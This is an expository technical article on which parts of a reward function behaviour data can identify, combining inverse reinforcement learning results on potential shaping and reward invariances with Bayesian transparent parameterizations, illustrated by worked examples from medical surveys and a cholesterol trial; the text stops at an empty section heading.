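# Separating a reward function into the part behaviour data can inform and the part set by the prior

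## Why several reward functions can fit the same behaviour

A reward function assigns a number to each action an agent can take in each situation, with higher numbers for better results. In inverse reinforcement learning, an analyst looks for a reward function that would explain the choices an agent has made. Economists have studied nearly the same problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest application they know of is a model of travellers' route preferences for Google Maps, with 360 million parameters and data from 110 million trips.

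Different reward functions can lead to exactly the same choices, so even unlimited data on those choices cannot show which one an agent has. This matters little for imitating the agent in the same surroundings, but it matters a good deal for predicting what the agent would do elsewhere. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give such predictions as the main reason for recovering the reward function itself. Rawat and Rust describe an example from economics, in which Gillingham and colleagues inferred Danish consumers' preferences over cars under Denmark's very high tax on new cars, then computed how the market would respond to other tax rates.

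Bayesian inference gives a probability distribution over reward functions even when the data cannot single one out. Part of that distribution reflects the observed choices, and part reflects only the analyst's prior assumptions. Gustafson (2005), in *On Model Expansion, Model Contraction, Identifiability and Prior Information*, gave the name "transparent parameterization" to a way of rewriting a statistical model that separates these parts. Gustafson's examples concerned mismeasured medical variables. Applying this method to rewards also requires results showing which reward functions produce the same behaviour.

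### Decision problems and soft-optimal choice

The standard model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state s and picks an action a. The transition probability T(s'|s,a) is the chance that state s' comes next, and the agent then receives a reward R(s,a,s'). A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1, so later rewards count for less. The return is the sum of these discounted rewards. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state, and its value in a state is the expected return from starting there and following the policy. As long as the environment stays fixed, R affects expected returns only through its average over the possible next states, so we can work with that average, r(s,a).

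A perfectly rational agent would always take an action with the highest expected return. Observations of such an agent reveal very little, since a constant reward makes every action optimal and therefore fits any behaviour at all. Much of the literature instead assumes a soft-optimal policy, which maximizes expected reward plus a bonus for entropy. The entropy of a choice, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), is zero when one action has probability 1 and largest when all actions are equally likely. A number λ, the temperature, sets the weight of the bonus. Three equations describe the result:

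Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ T(s'|s,a) V(s'), summed over next states s'

V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ), summed over actions a

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ)

Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting soft-optimally afterwards, and V(s) is the value of the state, including the entropy bonus. Every action has a nonzero probability, and better actions are more likely. The agent almost always chooses the best action when λ is close to zero, and its choice approaches uniform randomness as λ grows.

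Economists derive the same formulas from a different model, in which people always take the best action but have random shifts in taste that an observer cannot see. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two models give the same distribution of observed states and actions when the shifts follow a suitably scaled Gumbel distribution. So we cannot even tell from the data why choices look random.

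### A two-state example

Suppose there are two states, 1 and 2, and two actions, "stay" and "move". Moving always switches the state and staying never does. The discount factor is 0.5 and the temperature is 1. An observer has watched the agent long enough that sampling error no longer matters, and has found that it moves with probability 0.8 in state 1 and stays with probability 0.8 in state 2.

The observer wants four numbers: r(1,stay), r(1,move), r(2,stay) and r(2,move). Behaviour supplies only two, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1 and one of them fixes the other. Taking the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities in each state, log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39, turns the observations into conditions on the rewards:

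r(1,move) + 0.5 V(2) − r(1,stay) − 0.5 V(1) = 1.39

r(2,stay) + 0.5 V(2) − r(2,move) − 0.5 V(1) = 1.39

Each condition involves an immediate reward plus half the value of the state that follows. A large reward now and a valuable next state have the same effect on the agent's choice, and the observer sees only their combined effect. Solving the soft-optimal equations for this problem yields, among many others, these rewards:

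| What the reward pays for | r(1,stay) | r(1,move) | r(2,stay) | r(2,move) | V(1) | V(2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being in state 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.77 | 2.77 | 3.22 | 5.99 |
| Moving in state 1, staying in state 2 | 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 | 3.22 | 3.22 |
| Leaving state 1, with a charge for leaving state 2 | 0 | 2.77 | 0 | −2.77 | 3.22 | 0.45 |

The top row is easy to check. In state 1, neither moving nor staying earns an immediate reward. Moving leads to a state worth 5.99, half of which is 3.00, and staying leads to one worth 3.22, half of which is 1.61. The difference is 1.39, as it should be.

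All of these rewards produce the same behaviour, but they describe agents that care about different things. If each agent could choose its starting state once, an agent rewarded for being in state 2 would do better to start there. An agent with the middle-row reward would have no reason to prefer either state, and an agent with the bottom-row reward would do better to start in state 1.

### Potential shaping

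The rewards in the table differ by potential shaping, a change that Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) studied in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. It adds γh(s') − h(s) to the reward for going from state s to state s', where h is any function that gives a number to each state. With h(1) = 0 and h(2) = 2.77, this adds 1.39 for moving from state 1 to state 2, subtracts 1.39 for staying in state 2 and subtracts 2.77 for moving back. The reward for staying in state 1 does not change. Applying this change to the top row of the table gives the middle row, and applying it again gives the bottom row.

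Adding up the shaping terms along a path shows why behaviour stays the same. Over the first few steps they contribute

[γh(s₁) − h(s₀)] + γ[γh(s₂) − h(s₁)] + γ²[γh(s₃) − h(s₂)] + …

The γh(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γh(s₁) from the second. The γ²h(s₂) cancels in the same way one step later, and so on, and the sum telescopes. After T steps, only γ^T h(s_T) − h(s₀) remains. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, note that the first term goes to zero as T grows if γ is below 1 and h is bounded. The return therefore changes by −h(s₀), which depends only on where the agent starts. Every policy's return changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The entropy bonus depends only on the policy, so the soft-optimal policy does not change either. In the table, V(2) falls by 2.77 from each row to the next, and V(1) is constant.

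Cao and colleagues also prove a converse. Choose any value you like for each state, and exactly one reward r(s,a) gives the observed soft-optimal policy together with those values. They back this up with a count. With n states and k actions there are n × k unknown rewards, but a policy has only n × (k − 1) free probabilities, which leaves n numbers open. In the two-state example that is four minus two. (Other changes can escape detection too, among them changes to rewards in situations the agent never reaches, which *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes into account.)

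### Identified, partially identified and unidentified quantities

Two parameter values are observationally equivalent when they give the data the same probability distribution. Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, use this to define identification: a function of the parameters is identified if it takes the same value for any two equivalent parameter values. Subtracting the second condition in the two-state example from the first removes both state values and leaves

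r(1,move) − r(1,stay) − r(2,stay) + r(2,move) = 0

Every reward that fits the behaviour satisfies this equation, so the combination on its left-hand side is identified.

The single reward r(1,stay) is unidentified, meaning the data do not rule out any value for it. It is 0 throughout the table only for convenience. Adding 100 to all four rewards would not change any choice.

A quantity is partially identified if the data exclude some of its values but still leave more than one. Suppose the observer already knew that every reward lies between −3 and 3. The data would then limit r(1,stay) to values from −3 to 1.61. The upper limit is its value when the agent earns the maximum of 3 both for moving to state 2 and for staying there. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, apply the term to the whole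 reward function, because behaviour narrows it to a family of functions but not to a single one. They add that the ambiguity is harmless if every function in the family leads to the same outcome in the intended use.

### What a narrow posterior can hide

Bayesian inference starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the unknown quantities before any data are observed. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data under each possible value of those quantities. Multiplying the two and rescaling so that the total is 1 gives the posterior, the distribution that takes the data into account.

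Ramachandran and Amir applied this scheme to rewards in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). In their model, the probability of an action rises exponentially with its expected return, assuming the agent acts perfectly from the next step on, which differs slightly from soft-optimal choice. They gave an example of a four-state problem in which a large reward at any one of three states would explain the same behaviour, and concluded that the answer should be a distribution over rewards. For the prior, they suggested a uniform distribution when nothing is known, a Gaussian or Laplace distribution when most states should have rewards near zero, and a distribution with peaks at both ends for problems with a few valuable goals. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) infer posteriors over rewards from the raw pixels of Atari games.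 They also avoid a single estimate because many rewards fit the same behaviour.

If the prior is proper, meaning that its total probability is 1, a posterior always exists, even for an unidentified quantity, so the analyst cannot tell from the calculation that the quantity is unidentified. The statistician Dennis Lindley remarked in 1971 that unidentifiability "causes no real difficulty in the Bayesian approach", which San Martín and González (2010) cite as an example of the controversy and confusion around the subject. Lindley was right that the posterior can still be calculated, but its width does not show how much the data contributed to it.

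In an example from ecology, Cole (2017) fitted a model to data on lapwings, a wading bird. The data determine the product of two parameters but neither of them separately. The posterior standard deviation of one parameter, ρ, fell from 1.27 under a wide uniform prior to 0.73 under a tighter one and 0.21 under one tighter still. The last figure largely reflects the prior, which already had a standard deviation of 0.24 and a mean of 1.67, close to the posterior mean of 1.63. When Cole rewrote the model in terms of the product and used the same series of priors, the estimates stayed between 0.69 and 0.76.

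A narrow posterior can also be badly wrong. Gustafson simulated studies of 2,000 people in which two imperfect tests were the only evidence of how common an exposure was. The model had five unknowns, but the test results could determine at most three numbers. In one scenario, with a prior belief that both tests were good but fallible, the 80% intervals for the prevalence were only 0.11 wide on average, and they contained the true value in 4% of the simulated studies. When the prior was the same but the true error rates and prevalence were different, the intervals were about as wide and contained the true value every time. An analyst with a single data set could not have told from the width which case applied.

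Approximate computation can narrow a posterior further. Bajgar and colleagues point out that Chan and van der Schaar's earlier method tied the reward to a single estimate of the Q-values and so greatly understated the uncertainty.

In the two-state example, an analyst who puts a proper prior on the four rewards gets a posterior with a mean and a standard deviation for each. A long enough record of choices fixes two of the posterior's four dimensions. Along the other two, the likelihood is flat because changing the rewards in those directions doesn't change the predicted behaviour. The posterior still makes some rewards along these two dimensions more probable than others, but that difference comes entirely from the prior.

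## How a transparent parameterization works

In the two-state example, each of the four rewards depends only partly on what the agent's choices reveal. Gustafson's method replaces the original unknowns with new ones that separate what the data can reveal from what they leave open. The simplest example is a problem with missing data.

Gustafson (2020), in *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification*, analyses a survey that took blood samples from 787 people to estimate how common HIV was. Of the test results, 699 were negative, 52 were positive and 36 were missing. People whose results are missing may differ from the others, so the survey cannot show how many of the 36 were positive. Let p be the probability of a recorded positive result, m the probability that a result is missing, and s the share of missing results that are positive. The prevalence of HIV is then p + s × m. The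 survey's estimates are about 0.066 for p and 0.046 for m, so the prevalence is about 0.066 + 0.046s, which is between 6.6% and 11.2%. A larger survey of the same kind would give more precise estimates of p and m, but s could still be anything from 0 to 1.

### The definition and its two consequences

Let θ stand for all the original unknowns of a model, and write f(a | b) for the probability density of a given b. Gustafson's 2005 paper rewrites θ as a new set of unknowns φ, in two groups φ_I and φ_N, such that

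f(data | φ_I, φ_N) = f(data | φ_I)

The likelihood depends only on the identified part φ_I, not on the unidentified part φ_N. Gustafson called such a parameterization "transparent" because it makes the effect of nonidentifiability apparent. In the HIV survey, φ_N is s, and φ_I consists of m and the probabilities of a recorded positive and a recorded negative result. In the two-state example, φ_I contains the two log-ratios of 1.39, and φ_N contains the two other numbers needed to describe the four rewards.

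The analyst can still state the prior in terms of θ, since any proper prior on θ implies one on φ. We can always split that prior into a distribution for φ_I and a conditional distribution for φ_N:

f(φ_I, φ_N) = f(φ_I) f(φ_N | φ_I)

Multiplying by the likelihood gives the posterior, up to a constant:

f(φ_I, φ_N | data) ∝ f(data | φ_I) f(φ_I) f(φ_N | φ_I)

To find the posterior of φ_I alone, we integrate over φ_N. Only the last factor contains φ_N, and it integrates to 1 because it is a probability density. What remains is

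f(φ_I | data) ∝ f(data | φ_I) f(φ_I)

This is Bayes' rule for an ordinary identified model with φ_I as its only unknown. Dividing the joint posterior by this one leaves

f(φ_N | φ_I, data) = f(φ_N | φ_I)

So for any given value of φ_I, no data set, however large, changes beliefs about φ_N.

Statisticians knew the algebra well before 2005. Richardson, Evans and Robins trace this way of dividing parameters to Edward Leamer's 1978 book. Gustafson took the split of the prior into two factors from Philip Dawid's 1979 work on conditional independence and a 1999 paper by Alan Gelfand and Sujit Sahu. Jiang (2018), in *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification*, also credits Dale Poirier, who worked through many applications in 1998. Gelfand and Sahu studied improper priors, whose total probability is infinite, and showed that φ_I can have a proper posterior even when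 φ_I and φ_N together do not, provided that every value of φ_I can occur with every value of φ_N. Gustafson's paper added a way to calculate how well estimates from such models perform in large samples.

A transparent parameterization is not always easy to find. Jiang describes regressions in which each response is known only to lie within some interval, and sees no obvious way to define a φ_I that would make the data independent of everything else. *What Are the Limits of Posterior Distributions Arising From Nonidentified Models* offers an algorithm for some models where φ_I is hard to define.

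### Indirect learning

The second consequence concerns φ_N for a fixed value of φ_I. Without fixing φ_I, beliefs about φ_N can change, because we have to average the conditional prior over the posterior of φ_I:

f(φ_N | data) = ∫ f(φ_N | φ_I) f(φ_I | data) dφ_I

If φ_I and φ_N are independent in the prior, this average is the prior of φ_N. Otherwise, learning about φ_I also changes beliefs about φ_N, which Gustafson calls indirect learning.

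Whether the data change the distribution of φ_N can depend on the choice of coordinates. In the HIV survey, Gustafson uses a prior that is uniform over all possible values of the four probabilities (positive or negative, recorded or missing). Under that prior, s is uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of φ_I, so its posterior is also uniform, whatever the data. Suppose we instead choose φ_N to be s × m, the probability that a person is positive and has a missing result. This parameterization is also transparent, but the mean of φ_N falls from 0.25 under the prior to 0.024 under the posterior, entirely because the data show that few results are missing. Conclusions about the prevalence are the same in either set of coordinates, but an analyst who looked only at the second would see a large change in φ_N and might think that the survey was informative about the missing results.

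Some indirect learning follows from logic more than from the choice of prior. The probability s × m cannot exceed m, so if m is small, s × m must be small under any prior. Gustafson gives a less obvious example, a regression in which the explanatory variable is measured with error. Here φ_N is the variance of the measurement error as a fraction of the variance of the variable itself. Its prior was uniform from 0 to 1, and its true value in the illustration was 0.25. Unlimited data would exclude every value above about 0.56, because higher values would imply a negative variance for the remaining scatter around the regression line. If the values below that limit stayed uniform, their mean would be 0.28. Gustafson calculated a mean of about 0.19, and the difference comes from the priors on the other parameters of the regression. The indirect learning was useful in this example. With 250 observations,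 the typical error in the fraction was 0.066, compared with 0.25 for an analyst who fixed it at the prior mean of 0.5.

### The limiting posterior

As data accumulate, the posterior of φ_I normally concentrates on the true value, φ_I*. The posterior of φ_N then approaches f(φ_N | φ_I*), the conditional prior at that value. Together these make up the limiting posterior. Hyungsik Roger Moon and Frank Schorfheide rigorously proved this limit in 2012, according to Jiang. In the HIV survey, the limiting posterior for the prevalence is uniform between p and p + m, because s is uniform between 0 and 1.

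Often the quantity of interest depends on both parts. Write it as ψ = g(φ_I, φ_N). Its average over the conditional prior is a function of φ_I alone:

g̃(φ_I) = ∫ g(φ_I, φ_N) f(φ_N | φ_I) dφ_N

Averaging over φ_N first and then over φ_I shows that the posterior mean of ψ equals the posterior mean of g̃(φ_I). For HIV prevalence, g̃ is p + m/2, so the analyst's estimate settles at about 8.9% as data accumulate, whether the true prevalence is 7% or 11%.

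This step lets us apply standard large-sample theory to a model that is not identified. For a sample of size n, the expected squared error of the posterior mean is approximately

(g̃(φ_I) − ψ)² + v/n

where φ_I and ψ take their true values and v depends on how precisely the data measure φ_I and how steeply g̃ changes with it. The first term is a squared bias that remains however large n becomes. Once v/n is small compared with the bias, further data of the same kind are worth little. Gustafson remarked, in reply to comments on the 2005 paper, that this could be a reason to run smaller studies and spend the money elsewhere.

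### Two imperfect diagnostic tests

Gustafson's example uses two imperfect tests for an exposure, such as a past infection. Each test has a sensitivity (the probability that an exposed person tests positive) and a specificity (the probability that an unexposed person tests negative). The sensitivities are p₁ and p₂, the specificities are q₁ and q₂, and the prevalence of exposure is r. The model assumes that the two tests' errors are independent among people with the same true exposure status.

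The data consist of four counts: both tests positive, only the first positive, only the second positive, and neither. Their probabilities add up to 1, so three of them describe the data completely, and these three make up φ_I:

both positive: r p₁p₂ + (1 − r)(1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)

only the first: r p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − r)(1 − q₁)q₂

only the second: r(1 − p₁)p₂ + (1 − r)q₁(1 − q₂)

Gustafson completed the coordinates with φ_N = (r, p₁). Given φ_I, the analyst can choose r and p₁ within certain limits and solve for the other three unknowns. The middle row of the table below contains the true values in one of Gustafson's scenarios. The other two rows come from solving the equations with different values of r and p₁, rounded to two decimals.

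| Prevalence r | p₁ | p₂ | q₁ | q₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.97 |

In all three rows, about 21% of people test positive on both tests, 21% on the first only and 10% on the second only. We therefore could not determine from any number of test results whether 20% or 40% of the population was exposed.

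The usual remedy is to use an identified model. One can divide the population into two groups with different prevalences, such as two regions, and assume that each test has the same sensitivity and specificity in both. This gives six unknowns and six independent proportions from which to estimate them. Gustafson compared this model with the unidentified one, to which he added a crude prior. He used a uniform distribution for the prevalence and a single other distribution for every sensitivity and specificity, with a mean of 0.82 and most of its probability between 0.66 and 0.96.

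For the true values in the middle row and a sample of 2,000 people, the unidentified model's typical error in the prevalence was 0.015, based on large-sample theory. The identified model's error was about 0.12 when the two groups' prevalences differed by 0.1, and about half that when they differed by 0.2. This error grew without limit as the two prevalences approached each other, because dividing people into groups with equal prevalence adds no information.

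Jaeyong Lee, in a comment published with the paper, called this comparison unfair because the calculation for the unidentified model included the effect of the prior, while standard theory for identified models assumes so much data that the prior no longer matters. The paper's simulations support Lee. In 200 simulated studies with prevalences 0.07 apart, the unidentified model had a typical error of 0.019. The identified model's error was 0.064 with uniform priors but only 0.021 with the crude prior. The crude prior therefore accounts for nearly all of the advantage, and Gustafson drew much the same conclusion.

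The crude prior is a poor guide in a second scenario, the case from the previous section in which the 80% intervals contained the true prevalence only 4% of the time. The true prevalence was 0.15 and the first test had a specificity of 0.65, just outside the range that the prior treated as likely. The prior gave more probability to a more specific first test, which would produce fewer false positives. More of the observed positives then had to come from people who really were exposed, so the estimated prevalence was on average 0.074 too high. An interval 0.11 wide extends only about 0.055 to either side of its centre, so it usually missed the true value. Identification did not help much at this sample size. The two-group model had 6% coverage with the same prior and only 23% with uniform priors.

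These failures are consistent with Bayesian theory, under which intervals have correct coverage on average over true values drawn from the prior. When Gustafson drew the true values from the crude prior, the unidentified model's 80% intervals contained the prevalence 77% of the time, which is within sampling error of 80% for 200 simulations. For any particular true value, coverage can be anything from 0% to 100%. In *On the behaviour of Bayesian credible intervals in partially identified models*, Gustafson (2012) set out to quantify the intuition that intervals fail for true values that fit the prior poorly.

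### The cholesterol trial

The prior in the two-test example was fairly informative, but using a vague prior can also go wrong, as Richardson, Evans and Robins (2011) show in *Transparent Parametrizations of Models for Potential Outcomes*.

Their example is a trial of cholestyramine, a drug that lowers cholesterol. The trial assigned 165 patients to the drug and 172 to a placebo, but many in the first group did not take the drug as prescribed. Judea Pearl had earlier simplified the data by classifying each patient as taking the drug or not, and as improving (a fall in cholesterol of at least 28 units) or not. Of the patients assigned to the drug, 101 took it, and 78 of them improved. The other 64 did not take it, and 12 of them improved. In the placebo group, 14 improved.

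The quantity of interest is the average effect of everyone taking the drug, compared with nobody taking it. Patients in the model are either compliers, who take the drug if assigned to it, or never-takers, who do not. Each patient also has one of four response types, making eight combinations in total: helped by the drug, hurt by it, certain to improve either way, or certain not to improve either way. Pearl put a prior on the probabilities of the eight combinations and computed a posterior for the average effect.

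Richardson and colleagues began with a Dirichlet prior that gave each combination a weight of 1, which makes all possible sets of eight probabilities equally likely. They then raised the weight to 1.2 for never-takers whom the drug would help, and lowered it to 0.8 for never-takers who would not improve either way. The posterior for the average effect moved considerably. In an identified model such a small change should hardly matter, because the weights act like counts of imaginary patients and the smallest nonzero count in the data was 12.

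The two groups of never-takers differ only in what would happen if they took the drug, which they never do. The data therefore inform the total size of the two groups but not how that total divides between them. Let u be the share of these never-takers whom the drug would help. With prior weights of 1 and 1, u is uniform between 0 and 1 and has a mean of 0.5. With weights of 1.2 and 0.8, the mean is 0.6 and more of the probability lies near 1. The trial changes neither distribution. About 32% of patients belong to the two groups, so changing the weights raises the mean of the estimated effect by about 0.03, and a trial with a million patients would not reduce that difference.

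Some experts whom Richardson and colleagues consulted suspected that the prior was not diffuse enough and suggested giving each combination a weight of 1/8. This made the posterior more sensitive and gave it several peaks, because a Dirichlet prior with weights this small puts most of the probability for u close to 0 or 1. The prior that looks vaguer therefore amounts to a belief that the drug would help almost all of these never-takers or almost none of them. Changing the two weights to 3/16 and 1/16 moves the mean of u from 0.5 to 0.75.

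Richardson and colleagues recommend keeping the unidentified quantity visible. They take as φ_N the probability x that a never-taker would improve on the drug, and plot the posterior for the average effect separately for each value of x. Putting the trial's proportions into their formula gives

average effect ≈ 0.39 + 0.39x

Readers can then supply their own views about x. Someone who thinks never-takers would respond much like compliers, 77% of whom improved on the drug, sets x to about 0.77 and gets an effect of about 0.69. Someone who thinks the drug would do nothing for never-takers sets x to 0.19, their rate of improvement without it, and gets about 0.46. The data alone show only that the effect is at least about 0.39, subject to sampling error.

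Fabrizia Mealli and Fan Li objected that separating parameters in this way may lead analysts to treat them as independent in the prior when experts think they are closely related. Richardson and colleagues replied that parameterizations are like coordinate systems, and an analyst can use more than one. The analyst can state the prior in whatever terms suit the experts and then convert it, and any dependence between the parameters carries over.

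### Does the shape of the posterior mean anything?

With unlimited data from the cholesterol trial, a non-Bayesian analyst would report two limits between which the effect lies, and a Bayesian would also report a distribution that makes some values between them more probable than others. The set of values consistent with the data is called the identification region. Statisticians disagree about whether the shape of the posterior inside it is worth reporting.

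The case against relying on the posterior for the unidentified part, φ_N, is that once the identified part, φ_I, is known, the data add no information about φ_N: f(φ_N | φ_I, data) = f(φ_N | φ_I). Stephen Fienberg, commenting on Richardson and colleagues, said their message was that what comes out of the posterior for the unidentified part is essentially what went into the prior. Richardson and colleagues also warn about default priors. Suppose the data limit a quantity to values between −2 and 2, and the prior's 99% interval runs from −50 to 50. The posterior will be at least 20 times narrower than the prior, which makes the data look very informative. But its 99% interval could still run from −1.8 to −0.3 when the true value is 0.5.

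Gustafson, in another comment on the same paper, replied that the data can affect the shape too. In a trial that also has always-takers, who get the treatment even when assigned to the control group, two probabilities never affect the data: how often never-takers would do well with the treatment, and how often always-takers would do well without it. If both have uniform priors, then with unlimited data the posterior for the average effect is shaped like a trapezoid, with a flat top and sloping sides. The width of the identification region depends on the total share of never-takers and always-takers, and the width of the flat top depends on the difference between their shares. If compliers make up 60% of patients, the region is 0.4 wide. The flat top is 0.3 wide with 35% never-takers and 5% always-takers, but 0.1 wide with 25% and 15%. These shares can be estimated from the data, so two trials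 with the same identification region can lead to different posteriors.

Both sides are right about the mathematics. For any given φ_I, the shape is exactly the conditional prior. But the region is only a partial summary of φ_I, and the rest of φ_I can determine which conditional prior applies.

Gustafson (2011), in *Bayesian Inference in Partially Identified Models*, measures how much this is worth. An analyst with unlimited data reports a probability density for the quantity of interest, and the penalty is minus the logarithm of that density at the true value. The Bayes risk is the average penalty over many true values drawn from the prior. Gustafson compares four reports:

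- a uniform distribution over the identification region,
- the original prior for the quantity, cut off at the limits of the region,
- the best report that uses nothing from the data except the region,
- the full limiting posterior.

The advantage of the full posterior over the uniform distribution then splits into two parts, neither of which can be negative:

risk(uniform) − risk(full) = [risk(uniform) − risk(region only)] + [risk(region only) − risk(full)]

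The first bracket is the gain from combining the prior with the region properly, and the second is the gain from information in the data beyond the region. The same split works with the cut-off prior in place of the uniform distribution.

Gustafson calculated the risks for the trial with always-takers and for a genetics problem, which is to find how much an environmental exposure raises the chance of a disease among people with a certain gene. The data record genes and disease but not exposure, although the analyst knows how common exposure is. The analyst also assumes that exposure is independent of the gene and that the gene makes no difference to people who are not exposed. The table gives each reduction in risk and, in brackets, the typical increase in the density at the true value.

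| Gain | Trial with always-takers | Gene and environment |
|---|---|---|
| Best use of the region, compared with a uniform distribution | 0.088 (9%) | 0.189 (21%) |
| Best use of the region, compared with the cut-off prior | 0.141 (15%) | 0.154 (17%) |
| Full posterior, compared with the best use of the region | 0.024 (2.4%) | 0.003 (0.3%) |

The last row shows that data do contain useful information beyond the region, but in these two examples the amount is small, and Gustafson calls it negligible in practice for the genetic one. Most of the gain comes from the prior. In the genetic problem, the gain also depends on which prior the analyst picks. If all three disease risks have uniform priors, the limiting posterior is uniform over the region, so its shape adds nothing.

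Gustafson acknowledges that the calculation behind the larger gains draws the true values from the same prior that the analyst uses, which guarantees that the posterior has the lowest possible risk. To test how much this matters in the trial example, Gustafson drew the true shares of compliers, never-takers and always-takers from distributions increasingly unlike the analyst's prior. The posterior still did better than the uniform distribution, even when the difference was extreme.

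That check is less reassuring than it seems, because it varied only the shares of the three types, which belong to φ_I. The two probabilities that make up φ_N were always uniformly distributed, both in the analyst's prior and in the process that generated the true values. The conditional prior was therefore correct, and the limiting posterior remained the best possible report however much the shares varied. A test of the disputed part would have to change the distribution of φ_N. In the trial with 25% never-takers and 15% always-takers, a uniform distribution over the region has a density of 2.5. The posterior density is 4 at the centre of the region, but it falls below 2.5 for values more than about 0.11 from the centre and reaches zero at the edges. If never-takers would nearly always do badly with the treatment and always-takers would nearly always do well without it, the true effect lies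 close to the lower edge, and the uniform distribution over the region is the better report.

If Richardson and colleagues had to make a decision that depended on an unidentified quantity, they would use such a posterior based on their own considered prior, but not one based on a default prior. *Optimal Decision Rules* (2022) takes a different approach for analysts who have no prior they trust for φ_N. It averages over the parameters that the data identify, as a Bayesian would, and then guards against the worst case within the identification region.

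## Finding the reward changes that the data cannot detect

To split a reward function into an identified and an unidentified part, an analyst first needs to know which reward functions the data can distinguish. Skalse and colleagues worked this out for most kinds of data used to infer rewards. They treat each kind of data as a function f, which takes a reward function R and returns whatever unlimited data of that kind would reveal. For example, f(R) could be the agent's policy if the data are observed behaviour, or the probability that a person prefers one course of action to another if the data are comparisons. Two reward functions belong to the same equivalence class if f gives the same result for both. Together, these classes form the invariance partition of f.

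Skalse and colleagues do not mention transparent parameterizations, but their partition of reward functions translates directly into one. The distribution of the data depends on R only through f(R), so the identified part φ_I is the class that R belongs to, and the unidentified part φ_N is R's position within that class. Also, if an analyst could compute one kind of data from another, any reward change that leaves the original data the same must leave the computed data the same too.

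### Changes that can escape detection

Potential shaping is one such change, and Skalse and colleagues describe several more. Successor redistribution changes the rewards for different next states but keeps their average for each state and action. Suppose "move" succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. Raising the reward for success by 1 and lowering the reward for failure by 4 does not change the average, since 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0. Redistribution also allows any change to the reward for an impossible transition. In the two-state example, staying in state 1 never leads to state 2, so R(1,stay,2) could be a million without affecting the agent's behaviour. Redistribution cannot change a reward that depends only on the state and the action, as r(s,a) does.

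A mask lets the reward vary freely on some set of transitions, usually the unreachable ones. A transition is unreachable if it is not on any possible path from a possible starting state.

Some data limit potential shaping without ruling it out. Shaping lowers the return of a full trajectory by the potential of its starting state, so it changes the difference in return between two trajectories unless their starting states have the same potential. A person's comparisons of full trajectories therefore allow only shaping with equal potential at all initial states. If the person gives each trajectory an exact numerical score, the potential at those states must be zero.

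Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number. It keeps the ranking of policies the same but changes soft-optimal behaviour at a fixed temperature. If we double the rewards in the middle row of the earlier table (1.39 for moving in state 1 and for staying in state 2), the probability of the better action rises from 0.8 to 0.94.

### What each kind of data leaves open

The table below lists the main results of Skalse and colleagues. A Boltzmann-rational policy follows Ramachandran and Amir's model, in which the agent expects to act perfectly from the next step on. A fragment is a finite piece of a trajectory. In noisy comparisons, the log-odds of preferring one trajectory or fragment are proportional, with a known constant, to how much its return exceeds the other's. The last column gives the number of independent ways to change the four rewards r(s,a) in the two-state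 example without changing the data. This report calculates those numbers, assuming that either state can be the start.

| Unlimited data of this kind | Changes that remain undetectable | Two-state example |
|---|---|---|
| Q-values of a known policy, of an optimal policy or of the soft-optimal policy | Successor redistribution | 0 |
| Soft-optimal or Boltzmann-rational policy | Redistribution and potential shaping | 2 |
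| Trajectories sampled from either of those policies | The same, and a mask of unreachable transitions | 2 |
| Optimal policy that uses every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | 4, within limits |
| Trajectories sampled from that optimal policy | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in the states visited | 4, within limits |
| Exact return of each full trajectory | Shaping with zero potential at initial states, and a mask of unreachable transitions | 0 |
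| Noisy comparisons of full trajectories | Shaping with equal potential at all initial states, and a mask of unreachable transitions | 1 |
| Noiseless comparisons of full trajectories | At least the same, and positive scaling | At least 2 |
| Noiseless choices between gambles over full trajectories | Exactly the same, and positive scaling | 2 |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | A mask of impossible transitions | 0 |
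| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | At least positive scaling and a mask of impossible transitions | At least 1 |

Noisy comparisons of fragments reveal the most because they can include a fragment with no steps, whose return is zero. If a person prefers a single step to the empty fragment 73% of the time, and the constant in the rule is 1, the reward for that step is log(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1. Repeating this for every possible step gives the whole reward function. Real comparisons are seldom this varied. If all the fragments have the same length, for example, adding the same amount to every reward changes both sides of each comparison equally, so the change is again undetectable.

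Noisy comparisons are more informative than noiseless ones because the frequency of mistakes shows how far apart two returns are, whereas error-free answers show only which is larger. Skalse and colleagues stress that this advantage depends heavily on the assumed form of the noise and on having enough repetitions to measure each probability exactly.

Noiseless answers determine the reward more precisely in some problems than in others. Suppose an agent takes one rewarded step and then remains forever in a state that gives no reward. The answers show that the step's reward is positive, but they are consistent with any positive number. Now suppose a single state has two actions, with rewards of 1 and 1.5, and the discount factor is 0.5. Taking the first action twice has a return of 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, the same as taking the second action once. If a person reports this tie, the ratio of the two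 rewards is known and only their overall scale remains unknown.

The starting states also affect what the data can detect. If the agent in the two-state example always starts in state 1, then h(2) can differ from h(1), and noisy comparisons of full trajectories leave two dimensions of the reward undetermined instead of one. The comparisons then give no more information about the reward than the agent's policy does.

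### Undetectable directions as a linear subspace

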